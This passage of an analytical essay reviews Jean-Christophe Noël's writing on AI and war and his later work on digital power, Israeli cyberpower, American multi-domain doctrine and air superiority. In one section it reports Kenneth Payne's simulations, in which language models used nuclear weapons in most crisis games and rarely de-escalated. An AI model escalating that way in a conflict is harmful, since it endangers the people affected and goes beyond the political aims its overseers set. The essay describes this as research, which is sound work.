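The objection Noël left unanswered has become central. Israeli operators using Lavender, a targeting program, had only tens of seconds to approve a target. On the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International attributed the strike to out-of-date intelligence. No AI program had flagged the error. In both cases humans formally made the decision, but they relied on information they had little time or means to check.

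De Roucy-Rochegonde concludes from such cases that AI is already changing the nature of war because it changes the people who wage it. Their judgement weakens as their power grows, responsibility becomes harder to assign, and they come to exercise their will only by approving a system's proposals. Noël was more cautious. He accepted that war's nature would stay the same in the short and medium term and thought only strong AI might change it.

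Her evidence strongly suggests that human control is weaker in practice than on paper. It is less clear that the nature of war has changed. Governments still chose these wars for political ends and fought enemies who resisted, which is most of what Clausewitz meant by the term. Noël's caution about such a change seems justified, but he seems to have been too confident in the human supervisor.

### Where language models fit

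Noël expected the real break to come when a strong AI could draw on data from many fields to advise on strategy. General-purpose language models, and the agents built on them, can already give such advice. They write, program and plan across subjects, so they are far broader than ALPHA, but they can't yet do everything people do. Boko Haram, the Nigerian armed group, uses AI for both propaganda and making explosives. Describing these systems by how general they are would be more accurate than calling them weak or strong.

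Kenneth Payne, whose book had shaped Noël's ideas about machine strategy, tested three leading language models in 21 simulated nuclear crises. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that 95% of the games involved tactical nuclear use and 76% involved strategic nuclear threats. After an enemy strike, the models tried to de-escalate only 18% of the time.

Payne's results are far from violence adjusted to political need. Noël had pictured an advanced AI as a "pure spirit", logical and free of human weakness, and took his examples from programs that play chess and go, games with exact rules and a clear way to win. Language models learn largely from human writing, and a crisis has no agreed measure of success. Payne's results still come from simulations, as ALPHA's did, and they don't show what a government would do with such advice.

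## What has he worked on since 2018, and where does AI come in?

After his three AI texts of 2018, Noël returned to air power and also began writing about digital data as a source of power. AI is a minor theme in this later work. He discusses it most in a 2019 study of digital power and a 2021 article on American military concepts. He does not return to the question of a military revolution in any of his known publications since then.

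### New surface-to-air missiles

IFRI published his next study on 20 December 2018, sixteen days after the last of the AI texts. In *Les armées françaises face aux menaces anti-aériennes de nouvelle génération*, Noël, Paglia and Tenenbaum (2018) examined what modern air defences meant for French forces sent abroad. The threat from surface-to-air missiles had stayed low for three decades because of Western air superiority, but they found that it was growing again. Information technology had made the missiles more effective and resilient, and new exporters were selling cheap systems or reconditioning old ones. European forces had also spent too little for years on jamming or destroying enemy radars and missile launchers, known as suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD).

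They concluded that France had to accept the limits of its current forces and change what it bought, or it could lose the ability to carry out "entry operations", in which a force breaks into a defended region.

The study covers access denial, which was also the subject of Noël's 2017 dictionary entry. It is unclear how much of the study he wrote, since the three names are in alphabetical order. IFRI's summary doesn't mention AI.

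### Data as a source of power

Noël then moved further from aircraft with *What is digital power?* (2019), in which he defines digital power as any actor's ability to exploit digital data to help change others' behaviour on the international stage and achieve its own ends. He adapts this from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that one actor has power over another if it can get the other to do something it would not otherwise have done. Noël specifies digital data as the means and includes companies and individuals as well as states.

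This follows fairly naturally from the AI study, which he cites three times. In 2018 he presented AI as a way to make sense of more data than a military staff could handle. He then asked who collects the data and what they can do with it.

IFRI produced the study in partnership with Capgemini, a large consulting and technology company. Nicolet (2019), Capgemini's chief technology officer, used the definition at a conference in October, a month before publication. Capgemini sells digital services, so it stood to benefit if the subject looked important, but the study includes the usual notice that the opinions are the author's alone. Noël did more original research for this study than for the AI study, citing interviews with unnamed people on at least five dates.

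The author's note in the study is also fuller than IFRI's usual biography. Noël graduated from the air force academy, Sciences Po in Paris and the École de guerre (War College); the usual biography leaves out the last of these. In 2019 he was also teaching at Sciences Po.

His argument starts with networks. He compares cyberspace to the sea in the age of the British Empire, when ports were the nodes of a network centred on London and merchants, soldiers and pirates used the same waters. He also cites a rule proposed by Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, that a network's value rises with the square of the number of users, so going from five computers to ten raises it from 25 to 100. Noël notes that others have qualified this rule.

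Businesses were the first to exploit these properties. Users of the big platforms exchange data about their habits for convenient services, and Noël compares them to tenant farmers working someone else's land. He concludes that digital power works less by coercion or attraction than by "subjection", in which the target reveals its own weak points and anyone able to process the data can use them.

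Noël is more sceptical about digital power in battle. He follows the political scientist Thomas Rid, who regarded the best-known cyberattacks as modern versions of subversion, espionage and sabotage. A serious attack takes a long time to prepare, can fail if someone changes a password, and rarely works twice. Its main military use is to help other forces. In 2007, for example, Israeli operators hid their aircraft from Syrian radar during a raid on a suspected nuclear site. This supporting role is similar to the idea of AI as an "enabler", which Noël had taken from Michael Horowitz.

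He thought digital power had more effect in "political warfare", attempts to influence another country's politics without fighting. He expected bots to automatically spread false news tailored to each target. Language models have since made such messages easy to write.

His treatment of attack and defence is more careful than in 2018, when he argued that AI would favour the attacker. He gives the attacker the advantage in cyberspace too, because access is cheap, attacks are hard to trace, and an enemy can study a computer system at leisure. But he adds that defenders were catching up by building security into software from the start, setting up false paths to mislead intruders and getting better at identifying them. States had also begun to respond with physical force, as when an Israeli air strike destroyed a building used by Hamas's cyber operators in May 2019. Noël doesn't apply this reasoning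 to AI, but it suggests that an attacker's early advantage from AI might not last either.

Noël lists four requirements for digital power: a favourable ecosystem of public and private actors, control of data, a competitive edge in cyberspace, and links with other forms of power. He places AI under the third. The actors with the best models would have a "cognitive advantage" and could act earlier and more safely than their rivals. He concludes that AI will probably play "a decisive role" in the future of digital power, as more automation forces people to rethink their relationship with machines. He says little about how this would happen, and AI takes up only a few sentences of the study.

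Noël wrote that the digital power of companies had no influence in the military field, but Anthropic's dispute with the American government in 2026 shows that a supplier can now have some.

### Israel as a test case

Noël was already using Israel as one of his main examples in 2019. The army's Unit 8200 recruits hundreds of young people a year for cyber operations, and many later take their skills into private companies. The same state investment therefore strengthens both defence and industry.

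In *Israeli Cyberpower*, Noël (2020) attributes Israel's economic success in the cyber sector to an ecosystem that encourages digital innovation, supported by active digital diplomacy and military cyber capabilities that no neighbour can match. He also finds that rapid growth has exposed structural weaknesses in the economy, and asks what role Israel wants to play in the world as a democracy. This applies his fourth requirement, since technical success doesn't automatically produce national power. IFRI's summary of the findings doesn't mention AI.

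### Founding *Vortex*

The French Air and Space Force launched its journal *Vortex* in June 2021, to appear twice a year in French and English. In the first issue, Brigadier General Julien Sabéné, the director of CESA, called Noël "the instigator of this journal" and credited the launch to his "remarkable commitment". Noël thanked General Philippe Lavigne, then air force chief of staff, and General Éric Autellet, Lavigne's former colleague, for making it possible.

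No public source gives a date for Noël's departure as deputy editor-in-chief, and he may still hold the post. He was still contributing two years later, and the journal published its ninth issue, *Space*, in October 2025.

In *Foreword*, Noël says his two main aims were to explain debates on air power in language anyone could follow and to get airmen to write. He jokes about their reputation for preferring *Top Gun* to *Il dominio dell'aria*, the classic book on air power by the Italian general Giulio Douhet, and bets that many have ideas but nowhere to publish them. He also invited outsiders of any profession or nationality, because he thought nothing was worse than a closed circle. According to the French version, *Ouverture*, half the editorial board were serving or retired air force officers and half were civilian experts from universities and think tanks.

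He chose a "non-institutional" tone for the first issue's main subject, multi-domain operations, while the French forces were writing their own doctrine on it. The journal's independence was limited, since the air force owns it and the air force chief of staff wrote the opening article.

Noël hints at his view on drones once in the foreword, when he recommends an article in the issue as more nuanced than the headlines about the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Those headlines had announced a new era of warfare because Azerbaijan used loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

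A later text by Noël on AI would most likely be in the June 2022 issue of Vortex, *Puissance aérienne et nouvelles technologies* ("Air power and new technologies"). The defence ministry's library catalogue doesn't list the issue's articles, and it is unclear whether he wrote any of them. CESA credits him with the introduction to the June 2023 issue, on the Chinese air force. That issue was about twice the normal length, and 15 of its 27 articles were on aviation and technology in China.

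### Forty years of American concepts

Noël's article in the first issue, *The American origins of the Multi-Domain concept*, is the closest he has come to revisiting his 2018 argument. Multi-domain operations combine actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, so that success in one opens a brief opportunity in another. For example, a cyberattack might disable an enemy's missiles just long enough for aircraft to get through.

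Noël begins with the suspicion that such concepts are passing fashions. Stephen Biddle, whom he had also cited in 2018, argued that the basics of land combat, such as cover, dispersion and combining different arms, had not changed throughout the twentieth century. Noël asks whether the American concepts have something in common, leaving aside whether they are any good. He finds that they are all attempts to work out how new technology and the different services should fit together on a growing battlefield.

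In 1976 the US Army planned to stop a Soviet attack near the front line. AirLand Battle, the doctrine it drafted in 1981, added strikes on reinforcements up to about 150 km behind the front, which the army needed the air force to reach. In the 1990s, supporters of the revolution in military affairs imagined a battlefield 200 miles on each side. Chinese missiles with ranges of 1,500 to 4,000 km then extended the possible battlefield across an ocean. Multi-domain doctrine barely specifies a size, because it aims to break up a network of enemy systems by attacking its nodes and data links.

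Noël also sees a general trend towards integrating the services, though his own evidence is mixed. The US Air Force never adopted AirLand Battle, the Marines left the army's multi-domain project to write their own doctrine, and the navy thought it had been working this way for decades.

In Noël's account, AI first appears with the Third Offset Strategy of 2014, as a way to handle the mass of sensor data that overwhelmed human operators. He calls the strategy an extension of the RMA and notes that the focus on AI survived when the Trump administration dropped the name. He ends with Mosaic Warfare, a DARPA concept in which AI would rapidly assemble small units and automated platforms for one task, then break them up and recombine them for the next. This agrees with his 2018 view that weak AI would extend the RMA, although he doesn't cite the earlier study.

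His conclusion is more critical than the history before it. He calls the American approach "Jominian", after the strategist Antoine-Henri Jomini, who looked for fixed principles of war. He thinks American planners have repeatedly expected a proper understanding of technology to bring quick and decisive victories, and have relied on principles that leave out politics. His main example is Iraq, where American forces reached Baghdad in three weeks in 2003, but an insurgency and a civil war followed. He adds that even the quick victory proved little, because an embargo had weakened Iraq for more than ten years.

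### Air superiority in 2025

The latest work IFRI lists under his name is the January 2025 study by Gorremans and Noël. The title page lists Gorremans as author, with only "the participation of" Noël. Its five parts follow the way fighter crews prepare a mission, which the introduction calls a nod to the career of "the author", in the singular. The recommendations are therefore best read as Gorremans's. Noël presumably supports their general direction, but the study doesn't show which parts he worked on.

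Gorremans asks whether Western air forces, and the French in particular, can still win control of the air, and whether it is still worth the effort. He answers that it is, because the burden of gaining control is always smaller than that of losing the fight for it. Whether they can win it is a harder question, because dense air defences in Ukraine had neutralised both sides' air forces, which NATO countries had not faced in any of their campaigns since 1991.

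The study treats drones mainly as a threat. Together with long-range missiles, they can bypass or exhaust Western air forces, which prefer to win by attacking, so NATO countries must pay for defences they have neglected since the end of the Cold War. Gorremans expects stealth and SEAD to dominate air combat over the next decade. He also expects forces to gain an advantage if they stop relying on a few excellent aircraft and use enough sensors and weapons, working together, to saturate an enemy's defences.

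Part of the study covers a move towards "distributed" command and control. The term usually means dividing authority among several headquarters, so that an enemy can't halt air operations by destroying one. AI and autonomous aircraft have an obvious use in such a network, but neither appears in the summary, introduction or chapter headings, so they are not central to the argument.

Gorremans recommends that France first modernise the equipment and weapons of its existing fighters. In the longer term, he wants it to escape the "Augustine spiral", in which each generation of aircraft costs so much more that the fleet keeps shrinking. France would buy the most expensive capabilities only where it can't do without them, and mix aircraft that can survive inside enemy defences with others that fire from outside. He still lists stealth and the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD) as French gaps.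 Noël and his co-authors had warned about the SEAD gap six years earlier.

The Ukrainian case is also relevant to Noël's expectation that the side with better AI would win in the air before it won on land. If ground-based missiles can keep both air forces away, better cockpit software may not be enough to win in the air. This connection isn't in the study.

### Has he changed his mind?

IFRI's list of his publications, which runs to January 2025, has no title on AI after December 2018. He does not confirm or revise his answer in any easily found article, interview or talk from 2025 or 2026, though he may have discussed it in lectures or at closed events.

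Nothing in the texts of 2019 and 2021 suggests that he had changed his mind by then. His known views on AI and war predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the release of ChatGPT that November, the two events most likely to have changed those views.
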